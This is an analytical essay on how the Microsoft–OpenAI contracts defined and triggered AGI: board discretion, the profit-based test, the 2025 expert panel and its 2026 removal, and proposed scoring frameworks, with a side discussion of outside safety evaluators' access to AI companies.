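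That describes the procedure correctly, but it doesn't remove the concern. Microsoft stood to lose the most from a declaration of AGI, and it helped to screen the people who could make one. The messages, which Musk's lawyers selected to support his case, don't show that anyone chose a director because of the AGI clause. Business experience is also useful on a board that has just nearly destroyed its company, but it helps less in judging whether a system outperforms humans at most paid work. A board of business leaders would therefore have to depend on specialists.

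Those specialists would probably work for the company whose system they were assessing. In *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*, The Next Web reports that Nadella knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. He may not have known who worked there, but if the nonprofit had few or no staff of its own, its directors would have had nobody independent of the company to run tests or check the company's results.

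The October 2025 restructuring made it less clear which board would decide. In announcing its new terms with Microsoft, OpenAI wrote that the panel would act "once AGI is declared by OpenAI", but by then OpenAI had two boards, one for the nonprofit and one for the for-profit company. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit owned about 26% of the company but kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

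Directors who sit on both boards must weigh the stockholders' interests only when they act for the company, and even then not on safety and security questions. If the company's board votes on whether to declare AGI, their duty to weigh those interests therefore depends on whether the declaration is a safety question. The arrival of AGI would clearly affect safety, but a vote that mainly decides who may sell a model looks commercial, so a director could defend either classification.

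California's Attorney General obtained a partial separation of the two boards. Under the October 2025 memorandum, the chair of the nonprofit's safety committee may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board. This leaves one well-informed director who owes no duty to the company's stockholders and can ask awkward questions, but who cannot outvote the other directors.

If a clause takes effect only when the board makes a finding, and nothing obliges the board to consider the question, the directors can also avoid a decision by leaving it off the agenda. Their inaction is much harder to challenge than a finding, because critics of a finding can dispute the reasons for it.

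### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's promise to assist a suitable rival that is close to AGI, instead of competing with it, also relies on unspecified judgement. According to the Charter, a race in the last stages of development could leave too little time for safety precautions. If OpenAI joined the leading project, that project could slow down without OpenAI overtaking it.

The typical trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which amounts to a little over 29% a year if the chance is the same in each year. People with the same evidence could easily disagree about whether it has been met, with one putting the two-year chance at 30% and another at 60%. They would also need to agree on what counts as success, so every dispute about the definition of AGI would affect the forecast too.

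The wording is a poor fit for a race among several companies. Suppose two rivals each have a 40% chance of building AGI within two years. Neither meets the typical condition, but if their chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will succeed. OpenAI could keep competing with both in the kind of race the promise was meant to prevent. The condition works best when one project is well ahead of the others.

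OpenAI would also have to decide whether the rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious. There is no agreed test for either, and a competitor can usually find something to criticise in another laboratory's safety work. A company that did not want to stop competing could therefore accept that a rival was close to AGI but still decide that the rival did not qualify.

By default, OpenAI's management and directors would make these judgements. They would find this harder than assessing their own company's systems, because they can inspect OpenAI's unreleased models but not a rival's, so they would have to rely on published results, rumours, or whatever the rival chose to share. If they found that the condition was met, most of the burden would fall on OpenAI, which would have to give up its own attempt and help a competitor.

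The Charter also gives the directors a respectable reason to hesitate. In a May 2025 letter to California's Attorney General, OpenAI (2025) quoted the Charter's statement that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society. The two commitments are compatible if OpenAI stays at the frontier until another suitable project is clearly ahead, and then makes its staff and computers available to that project. But a board that wanted to keep competing could cite the need to stay at the cutting edge for as long as the rival's lead was debatable.

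### What the courts were asked

In his 2024 complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *OpenAI Sued by Elon Musk for Violating Non-Profit Charter*, Musk asked a court to find that OpenAI had already reached the threshold of AGI with GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI's board had not made that finding, and Musk acknowledged that the decision belonged to the board. Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, so on his argument OpenAI had no right to give Microsoft GPT-4.

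Musk's best evidence came from Microsoft, whose scientists had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. The statement was awkward for Microsoft, which would lose its rights if AGI arrived. But the words in brackets weaken it considerably, since an incomplete version of AGI is most naturally read as something that is not yet AGI. The claim was even weaker under the definition in the 2019 contract, because GPT-4 mostly answered questions one at a time and could not have done most paid jobs on its own.

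No court ruled on the claim. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August. By the trial in spring 2026, the main question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use donated money for the purpose the donors intended. A jury can decide that without knowing whether any system is AGI. In *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*, The Information reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing AGI's risks in detail.

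The parties' descriptions of AGI changed with the setting. In an April 2025 court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) described it as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", without mentioning autonomy or economically valuable work. The trial exhibits that Field lists include a March 2026 social media post in which Musk predicted that Tesla would be "one of the companies to make AGI". The post doesn't strictly contradict his complaint's claim that GPT-4 had reached the threshold for AGI, because several companies could each build an AGI. But three years after GPT-4's release, Musk was describing AGI as something Tesla had yet to achieve.

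OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the nine jurors, who had only an advisory role, found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted their finding on May 18. They had deliberated for less than two hours after a three-week trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which also reported that Musk would appeal. Even if he overturned the ruling on the deadline, the remaining dispute would be about the charitable trust, not about whether GPT-4 was AGI.

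Microsoft, as a party to the contract, could have brought a case that tested the clause more directly, but it had no reason to sue unless the board declared AGI. In that case, the rule that protects directors from their own stockholders would not automatically have protected OpenAI, because Microsoft would have been enforcing its own contractual rights. The result would have depended on how the contract described the board's power. If the contract gave the board sole discretion, a judge would probably have asked only whether the directors had decided honestly. If it merely gave the board the task of applying the definition, the judge might have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" means and whether the system could do it.

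## Defining AGI by the profit it could earn

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the two companies reportedly added a second test for AGI to their contract. Under this test, "sufficient AGI" meant a system capable of generating the maximum profits that OpenAI could owe its early investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI's board kept its separate power to declare AGI under the 2019 definition.

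### What the test required

The Information described the test in December 2024. According to the passage that Willison reproduces, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. According to WIRED's 2025 account, evidence that a system could earn the money was enough, and OpenAI did not have to earn it first.

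The $100 billion figure is a total, but Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*, written without access to the original report, took it to mean $100 billion a year and called the definition "patently ludicrous". A total is a much lower threshold, since a system that earned $10 billion a year in profit would reach it in ten years.

Published accounts disagree about how the profit test related to the Charter's definition. The Information's "only when" suggests that profit was the sole test. The Decoder, summarising the same report, describes profit as an extra condition for systems that already outperform people at most commercially valuable work, which would have made AGI harder to declare. In June 2025, The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* presented the capability and profit tests as two triggers, either of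 which would suffice, making AGI easier to declare. This later account is more plausible because it gives a date and a separate procedure for the profit test. It also fits the published 2019 contract, which uses the Charter's wording.

The amount is uncertain too. California Insider reports that lawyers at the 2026 trial showed a January 2023 memo, addressed to Microsoft's board, that gave the company a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. The target was due to rise with inflation, which would have brought it to the high nineties by the end of 2024. The Information's figure of about $100 billion could be that adjusted target, or it could include other early investors.

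If the test covered every investor, the threshold was far higher. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits who testified for Musk, said OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay all its investors the amounts they were targeting. Siegler writes that Microsoft was entitled to 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, and 49% after that. At those rates, OpenAI would have had to earn about $179 billion before Microsoft received its $92 billion ($13 billion/0.75 + $79 billion/0.49).

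The Decoder reports that OpenAI's board would make the finding but Microsoft had to approve the method. WIRED reports that Microsoft had to agree to the finding but could not refuse unreasonably. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because most of the argument over a profit forecast is about method. Under either, Microsoft had more influence than under the 2019 definition, when its only remedy was to sue.

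Meeting the test would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and let OpenAI sell its products through other cloud companies, according to Futurism. It is less clear whether Microsoft would also have lost access to the technology. Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025) describes "limited access" after AGI, but a source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. Musk's lawyer also said in court that the 2023 agreement extended Microsoft's access to AGI. The safer reading is therefore that Microsoft could have kept using OpenAI's models, but its competitors could have sold them too.

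### Why the profit cap suggested this figure

The figure came from OpenAI's financial structure. In March 2019 OpenAI set up what it called a "capped-profit" company. Each investor negotiated a maximum return in advance, and any return above that would belong to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

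Microsoft was not part of that round, and later investors got lower multiples. In 2021 Altman said the cap was in "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The $92 billion figure for Microsoft was about seven times its $13 billion investment.

Like the AGI clause, the cap let investors profit from OpenAI's progress without owning all the gains from a technology that might transform the economy. Once investors had received their maximum, any further profit belonged to the nonprofit, so a system that could earn the maximum could cover everything investors were owed. The companies had also already agreed on the amount, so they could avoid arguing about how to measure intelligence.

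Microsoft's exclusive rights would have ended when a system was able to earn the money, possibly years before Microsoft received it. A mortgage is similar, except that the lender keeps its claim on the house until the borrower has repaid the loan. If the forecast was too high, Microsoft would have given up its exclusivity and might never have received its full return, which explains why it would want a say over how the forecast was made.

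The target was also due to rise from 2025, by 20% a year on top of inflation, until Microsoft had received it. Even without inflation, $92 billion would have become $110 billion after one increase and $191 billion after four. The Decoder reported that the figure had risen by June 2025, which suggests that the AGI threshold rose with the target. In that case, OpenAI's forecasts would have had to grow by at least 20% a year to keep pace with it.

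The October 2025 restructuring allowed OpenAI's for-profit arm to issue ordinary shares, Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft exchanged its share of profits for a stake of roughly 27%, which OpenAI valued at about $135 billion. According to GeekWire, the deal removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. Because the value of a 27% stake rises with the value of the company, no fixed amount would pay OpenAI's investors in full any longer. The companies could have kept the $100 billion figure, but it would no longer have matched an amount OpenAI owed.

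The change also affected what the nonprofit stood to gain from AGI. Under the 2023 terms that Schizer described, it would have received about $6 billion of the first $275 billion in profit and everything after that. If we ignore the annual increases and any later dilution, its present 26% stake gives it more than those terms would have unless total profits exceed about $363 billion. The nonprofit therefore does worse under the new terms in the extremely profitable outcomes for which OpenAI designed the cap.

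### Forecasting the profit

No test of a system's abilities can show that it will earn $100 billion, so OpenAI would have had to forecast sales, prices and costs. Suppose a new system earns a 30% profit margin on $60 billion of revenue in its first year, for a profit of $18 billion. Rivals then copy its features and cut their prices, and its profit falls by 15% every year, to $15.3 billion in the second year, about $13 billion in the third, and so on. The total profit over all years is 18/0.15, or $120 billion, which is above the $100 billion threshold.

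If the profit shrinks by 25% a year instead, the total is 18/0.25, or $72 billion, and the same system fails, though only the competition has changed. The cutoff is a decline of 18% a year, and it is hard to imagine anyone forecasting the AI market accurately enough to tell 17% from 19%.

Other reasonable choices can also reverse the result. Each row of the table after the first changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

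| Assumption | Total profit | $100 billion test |
|---|---|---|
| Profit shrinks 15% a year, all years count | $120 billion | Passes |
| Profit shrinks 25% a year | $72 billion | Fails |
| Only the first ten years count | $96 billion | Fails |
| The margin is 20% instead of 30% | $80 billion | Fails |
| Later profits are discounted at 10% a year | $79 billion | Fails |

When companies value an investment, they normally discount future money, which means treating it as worth less than money today. A contract could specify in advance the discount rate and the number of years, but not how quickly rivals would catch up.

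These choices matter because Microsoft could not refuse unreasonably. A court applying that rule would probably have asked whether Microsoft's objection was defensible, even if OpenAI's forecast was too. Microsoft could have defended the choices behind any of the failing rows in the table, so the rule would have protected OpenAI from a refusal in bad faith but not from one based on cautious accounting.

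The forecast also depended on the result of the test. Microsoft would remain the exclusive seller unless the system passed. Passing would let OpenAI sell the system through more cloud companies, which would probably raise its profits. The parties would have had to agree which result the forecast should assume.

OpenAI could have tried to avoid the arithmetic by citing its own share price. A 27% stake worth $135 billion values the whole company at $500 billion, and investors would be unlikely to pay that unless they expected total profits well above $100 billion. Microsoft's best answer would have been that the price included expected profits from systems OpenAI had yet to build, while the test counted only systems it had already developed.

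### OpenAI's results in 2026

OpenAI's revenue is now close to the example's starting point. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), but had not grown in two months.

OpenAI is far from making the profits in the example. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. At a 30% margin, it would have made $3 billion on that revenue. The loss was $10.1 billion in the second quarter, on revenue of $6.7 billion.

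OpenAI's existing systems could be profitable even if the company loses money, because much of its spending goes on future systems. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) describes audited accounts for 2025 in which the result depends heavily on which costs are counted. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion. Subtracting only the direct cost of providing its products leaves a profit of about $5.6 billion. Subtracting marketing and administration as well gives a loss of about $1.7 billion, and including research and development brings the operating loss to $20.9 billion. The net loss was $38.5 billion, largely because of an accounting charge for changes in the value of investors' convertible interests.

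A company that stopped developing new models would soon lose customers to competitors that continued. OpenAI could argue that research on the next model is not a cost of the present one, but a profit forecast should include that research unless it shows profits shrinking quickly.

Competition like that in the example already exists. Dina reports that "aggressive price cuts" helped OpenAI's sales recover in the third quarter, and that its competitor Anthropic had revenue of almost $17 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 15%. The two companies count some sales through partners differently, so their revenues are only roughly comparable. Anthropic's margin shows that a leading AI company can make an operating profit, at least on an adjusted basis, but it is half the margin in the example.

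### Systems the test would misjudge

A narrow product could pass the test if it were profitable enough. According to Futurism, OpenAI's executives discussed declaring AGI on the release of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Such an agent might well earn $18 billion a year and keep most of its customers for a long time. It would then count as sufficient AGI even if it could only write software.

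A general system could fail the profit test if several companies had equally good ones, because competition would push prices down towards costs. With a 5% margin, the $60 billion of revenue in the example would yield a profit of $3 billion in the first year and $20 billion in total, although customers would be getting the same work. Most of the benefit would go to those customers and show up in the wider economy, where Nadella thought the real test was 10% annual growth in world output.

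A general system could also fail the profit test because a government restricted its sale or because OpenAI decided that releasing it was too dangerous. OpenAI might reply that the system still had the "ability" to earn the money. The forecast would then have to assume a market in which OpenAI was free to sell, with invented prices and competitors. The test also conflicts with OpenAI's mission, because a system would be less likely to qualify as AGI the more cheaply the company shared its benefits.

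The natural reply is that Microsoft and OpenAI wanted to divide money, not define intelligence. This is mostly convincing as far as the two companies are concerned. Once a product can pay investors in full, they have little need for exclusive rights, whether the product is narrow or general. If a general system earns almost nothing, they have a fair claim to keep those rights because they are still waiting for their return. Thurrott objects that AGI is "fundamentally a technical term", but the companies could have given the threshold any name.

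The reply is weaker with respect to the public's interests. The Decoder describes the original clause as a way to keep a single profit-driven company from controlling world-changing technology. A powerful system that earned little would still be that kind of technology, but Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights if profit were the only test. If profit was one of two triggers, as the later reports suggest, the board could still have declared AGI under the Charter's wording, so the weakness matters much less.

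A forecast is a complicated tool even for dividing money. The companies could instead have ended Microsoft's exclusivity once it had received a fixed sum. Their 2026 agreement uses a similar limit for a different purpose, capping the total revenue that OpenAI shares with Microsoft at $38 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026). Accountants can apply that cap just by adding up the payments. But a limit based on profits actually paid would have been bad for OpenAI in 2023. As late as December 2024, it did not expect an annual profit until 2029, and the contract ran only to 2030, so Microsoft would probably have kept its exclusivity for the whole term. A forecast gave OpenAI a chance to end it sooner.

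## The outside expert panel of 2025 and the end of the clause in 2026

On October 28, 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI ended the OpenAI board's sole power to decide that AGI had arrived. OpenAI announced that an "independent expert panel" would verify any AGI declaration it made. The arrangement lasted six months, and OpenAI made no such declaration, so the panel had nothing to verify. There is no public record that the companies appointed anyone to it.

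### The October 2025 terms

Under the new process, OpenAI would declare AGI, the panel would verify the declaration, and some of Microsoft's rights would then end. On the published terms, the panel could act only after a declaration, so it could reject a premature one but could not prevent OpenAI from delaying one.

AGI affected some of the companies' rights and left others alone.

| Term | What would end it | Latest date |
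|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive licence, and Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to other companies' software | "Until" AGI | None published |
| Revenue sharing between the companies | The panel verifies AGI | None published |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | The panel verifies AGI | End of 2030 |
| Limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology | OpenAI declares AGI | None published |
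| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Nothing to do with AGI | End of 2032 |

The change in the last row was a large gain for Microsoft, whose rights now covered models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, wrote that Microsoft appeared to have won substantial concessions. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI could have lost up to $10 billion in funding if it had missed its year-end deadline for restructuring.

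If the panel had verified AGI, Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's research, which the companies defined as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. Microsoft would have kept its rights to the design of the released models, their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running them. But research also included models that OpenAI meant only for internal use, so OpenAI could apparently have kept its most advanced systems from Microsoft by not releasing them.

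The announcement used three different triggers: AGI itself, a declaration of AGI and the panel's verification. Suppose OpenAI declared AGI in March and the panel agreed in September. The limits on Microsoft's computing power would have ended in March, while revenue sharing and the research rights would have continued until September. Exclusivity, the most valuable of Microsoft's rights, could have ended in either month, or earlier if "until AGI" meant the day a system first met the definition. The full contract may have removed this ambiguity by defining AGI as something the panel had verified.

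### Expert determination and arbitration

The panel resembles expert determination, in which the parties to a contract have an outside specialist settle a factual question. Companies often use it in the sale of a business. When the buyer and seller disagree about the accounts, they send the disputed figures to an accounting firm and agree to accept its answer.

Arbitration is closer to a private trial, in which arbitrators hear evidence and argument from both sides and can usually decide questions of law as well as fact. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act lets a court appoint an arbitrator if the agreed method fails, and set aside an award for fraud, evident partiality or a refusal to hear important evidence. An expert can usually investigate without a hearing and answers only the question in the contract. Where the law treats the two procedures as distinct, the arbitration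 statute does not fill gaps in an expert's instructions, so the parties have to write more of the rules themselves.

Delaware's courts distinguish between experts and arbitrators. In *Penton Business Media Holdings v. Informa* (2018), the contract required an accounting firm to act "as an expert and not as an arbitrator". The Court of Chancery let the firm decide the accounting dispute but kept the authority to interpret the contract. A year earlier, in *Chicago Bridge & Iron v. Westinghouse*, Delaware's Supreme Court had refused to let an independent auditor decide most of a claim worth about $2 billion, because the contract gave the auditor a much narrower role.

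The same division would have caused trouble for an AGI panel. Specialists can test factual questions, such as whether a model handles payroll better than a clerk, but deciding whether "economically valuable work" includes physical work requires interpreting the contract. If the panel's members were experts in the legal sense, a judge might have had to settle that interpretation before they could finish the factual work.

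In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services*, the English Court of Appeal held that parties who agree to accept an expert's decision are bound by it even if it is mistaken, provided the expert followed their instructions. Under *Nikko Hotels v MEPC*, however, the decision is void if the expert answered the wrong question. Under these rules, the panel's decision would have bound both companies even if it had graded some tasks badly. But if the panel had asked whether a system matched humans when the contract required it to outperform them, either company could have asked a court to disregard the result.

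Microsoft and OpenAI have not made public whether they chose expert determination or arbitration, or which jurisdiction's law governed their agreement. The word "expert" in a press announcement is only weak evidence that they chose expert determination.

### What the companies left out

Microsoft (2025) attached the announcement to a filing with the US securities regulator but did not attach the contract. Neither company published:

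- who would sit on the panel
- who would appoint them
- the definition they would apply
- how sure they would have to be
- what evidence they could see
- how long they would have
- whether anyone could appeal

The contract may have covered all of this. But outsiders could not tell whether the panel would be a real check on OpenAI.

*Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* noted at the time that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members or how they would be selected. If OpenAI appointed everyone, the panel would have added little to the board's decision. On three-member panels, each side commonly picks one member and those two choose the third, who often has the deciding vote. Finding a neutral third member would have been hard, because many of the people who know most about advanced AI have worked for the leading laboratories, own shares in them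 or depend on them for funding. Experts with ties to Amazon or Google could also have had conflicts, because both companies sell cloud computing and stood to gain if Microsoft's exclusivity ended.

The definition of AGI determines what kind of expert the panel needs. To apply the 2019 wording, it needs people who can test AI systems on paid work, but to apply the $100 billion profit test, it needs accountants and economists. The companies did not disclose whether the 2025 contract kept one test, both or neither. Altman was also losing interest in the term. According to The Decoder, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" then, rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

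"Verified" could also mean either that the panel decided the question afresh or that it only checked whether OpenAI's conclusion was reasonable. A recent assessment at Anthropic shows why the choice could matter. In the public version, released in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this conclusion was less certain in the private version, and that METR, working from the figures there, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In a review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. If a panel found it merely plausible that a system was AGI, OpenAI's declaration would fail a more-likely-than-not test, but might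 pass if the panel only had to decide whether OpenAI's view was reasonable.

If OpenAI paid Microsoft a fifth of $50 billion in annual revenue, a panel that took six months longer to verify AGI would cost OpenAI $5 billion. But a short deadline could lead to a poor answer or none. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The same survey reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken too long. An AGI panel would have faced a much broader question, and its contract would have needed a rule for what happened if the panel could not decide.

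Without a rule on appeals and repeat declarations, the panel's rejection of an AGI declaration might have settled little. OpenAI could have made another declaration with its next model a few months later, and it needed the panel to accept only one. Microsoft would have wanted a waiting period between declarations, or at least a requirement that OpenAI present new evidence.

### What outside evaluators have been allowed to see

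No panel could have assessed an unreleased system without help from OpenAI. The closest public comparisons are the agreements under which outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026. These agreements concern safety, and no payment between companies depends on the evaluators' results, but they show what AI developers have been willing to accept.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members also received company equipment and workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded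 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the most detailed terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Company's control over the report | Can require some redactions, cannot block publication | Can request redactions of confidential information | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
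| May the evaluator disclose the effect of redactions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's terms for reviewers had recently become more generous. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions.

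The broader access produced a report that was harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not supply the missing material even to Parliament. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

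Redactions would have been less of a problem for Microsoft than for the public. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's research methods until the panel ruled, so OpenAI would have had little reason to hide the evidence from it. But OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, and most people would have had to take the panel's conclusion on trust.

Some of OpenAI's terms for its assessors would be unsuitable for a contract dispute because they would let one party choose the judges and control the evidence. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether they get more access. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board, all of whom would be on OpenAI's side in a dispute with Microsoft. A rule like the one that bars Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models could also prevent a panel from explaining its decision about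 an unreleased system. The terms are reasonable for a voluntary six-week pilot, for which Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI.

Conversations with staff are also restricted. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that assessors could speak freely only with pre-approved staff and could not read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to others and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.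 Conversations with staff could be essential for an AGI panel, because engineers know which demonstrations failed before one worked.

### From "unchanged" to gone

The last public reference to the panel came on February 27, 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, OpenAI (2026) said that the October terms still applied and that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, and Azure kept most of its exclusive rights to host OpenAI's models. The statement confirmed that the contract contained a definition of AGI, but the companies again did not publish it.

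Two months later the two companies replaced the arrangement. Under the amendment of April 27, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before but up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress.

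Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could have ended those payments by reaching AGI and convincing the panel. Now it has to pay until 2030 or until the payments reach the cap. In return, OpenAI ended Microsoft's exclusivity without having to prove anything about its technology. Microsoft no longer risks losing the payments to a declaration of AGI.

OpenAI gave general reasons for the change, writing that the companies wanted to simplify the partnership and that greater predictability would help both build AI platforms at scale. The announcement did not mention AGI or the panel. The Verge and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* agreed with Willison that the AGI clause was gone, and Greg Brockman has since said that AGI is no longer a contractual trigger.

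Commentators attributed the amendment to the cloud business. According to a report in The Information cited by The Decoder, the talks began because Microsoft feared that OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon would breach the Azure contract, and Altman and Nadella negotiated the changes personally. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, thought that Microsoft was using the amendment to approve what was already happening. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and its cloud division was to distribute OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents.

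Foley also quotes fellow analysts Wes Miller and David Berry. Miller thought the amendment would distract regulators worried about Microsoft locking in its customers, and took it as an admission that neither company was clearly in the lead any more. Berry emphasised that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working with Anthropic. These explanations are compatible, but the Amazon deal best accounts for the timing. Microsoft also had a large interest in OpenAI's sales, because OpenAI's commitments made up about $281 billion, or 45%, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, and OpenAI could pay more easily if it also sold through Microsoft's competitors.

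The April announcement covers models and products but does not mention research methods. Under the October terms, Microsoft could use those methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030. Microsoft may still have those rights until 2030, or it may have given them up along with its exclusivity.

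## Scoring AI against human mental abilities

The 2019 contract gave OpenAI's board a description of AGI but no test for it, and the companies have not published any test from the 2025 contract. Since 2023, researchers have proposed ways to replace such descriptions with a grade or a score, usually by comparing AI systems with people on mental tasks. A clause that adopted one of these proposals would give the parties something to measure, but they would still have to agree on which people to compare the system with and how to combine the results.

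### Levels of AGI

In their 2023 framework for Google DeepMind, Morris and colleagues sort AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system reaches at least the 90th, an "Exceptional" system reaches at least the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

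The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so evaluators would compare a system's English writing with that of people literate and fluent in English. A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging overall because they were still weak at mathematics and factual accuracy.

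Levels could keep a contract from tying all the money to a single decision. For example, a licence could become non-exclusive when a system reached Competent and end when it reached Expert. But the framework requires a system to reach the standard on "most" tasks, which repeats the Charter's vaguest word, and it doesn't list the tasks. Morris and colleagues write that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard benchmark, which did not exist at the time.

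The framework also has only two categories of generality, narrow and general, and no category between them for a system that handles a third of all cognitive tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead sets out several levels of generality. Aguilera Briones raises a more practical problem for a contract: no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. If Microsoft and OpenAI had used it in their contract, they would have been relying on Google, a competitor of both.

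OpenAI has a scale of its own. According to The Decoder, which cites Bloomberg, the company showed staff five levels in July 2024:

1. chatbots, which use natural language
2. reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. agents, which can take actions
4. innovators, which can make new inventions
5. systems that can do the work of an entire organisation

These levels describe kinds of work, without percentiles or a human comparison group. Fortune (2024) asked which level would count as AGI, which the scale does not specify. The fifth level, doing the work of an entire organisation, is beyond any one human. A system could also reach the levels out of order, for example by making discoveries in mathematics before it could act reliably in an office.

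OpenAI also wrote a paper called "Five Levels", which it did not release. WIRED reported in 2025 that the paper could complicate the company's talks with Microsoft. If OpenAI had published a scale and then declared that a system low on that scale was AGI, Microsoft could have cited OpenAI's own paper in court.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) is the most detailed proposal for scoring AI with a single number. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". The paper's 33 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew.

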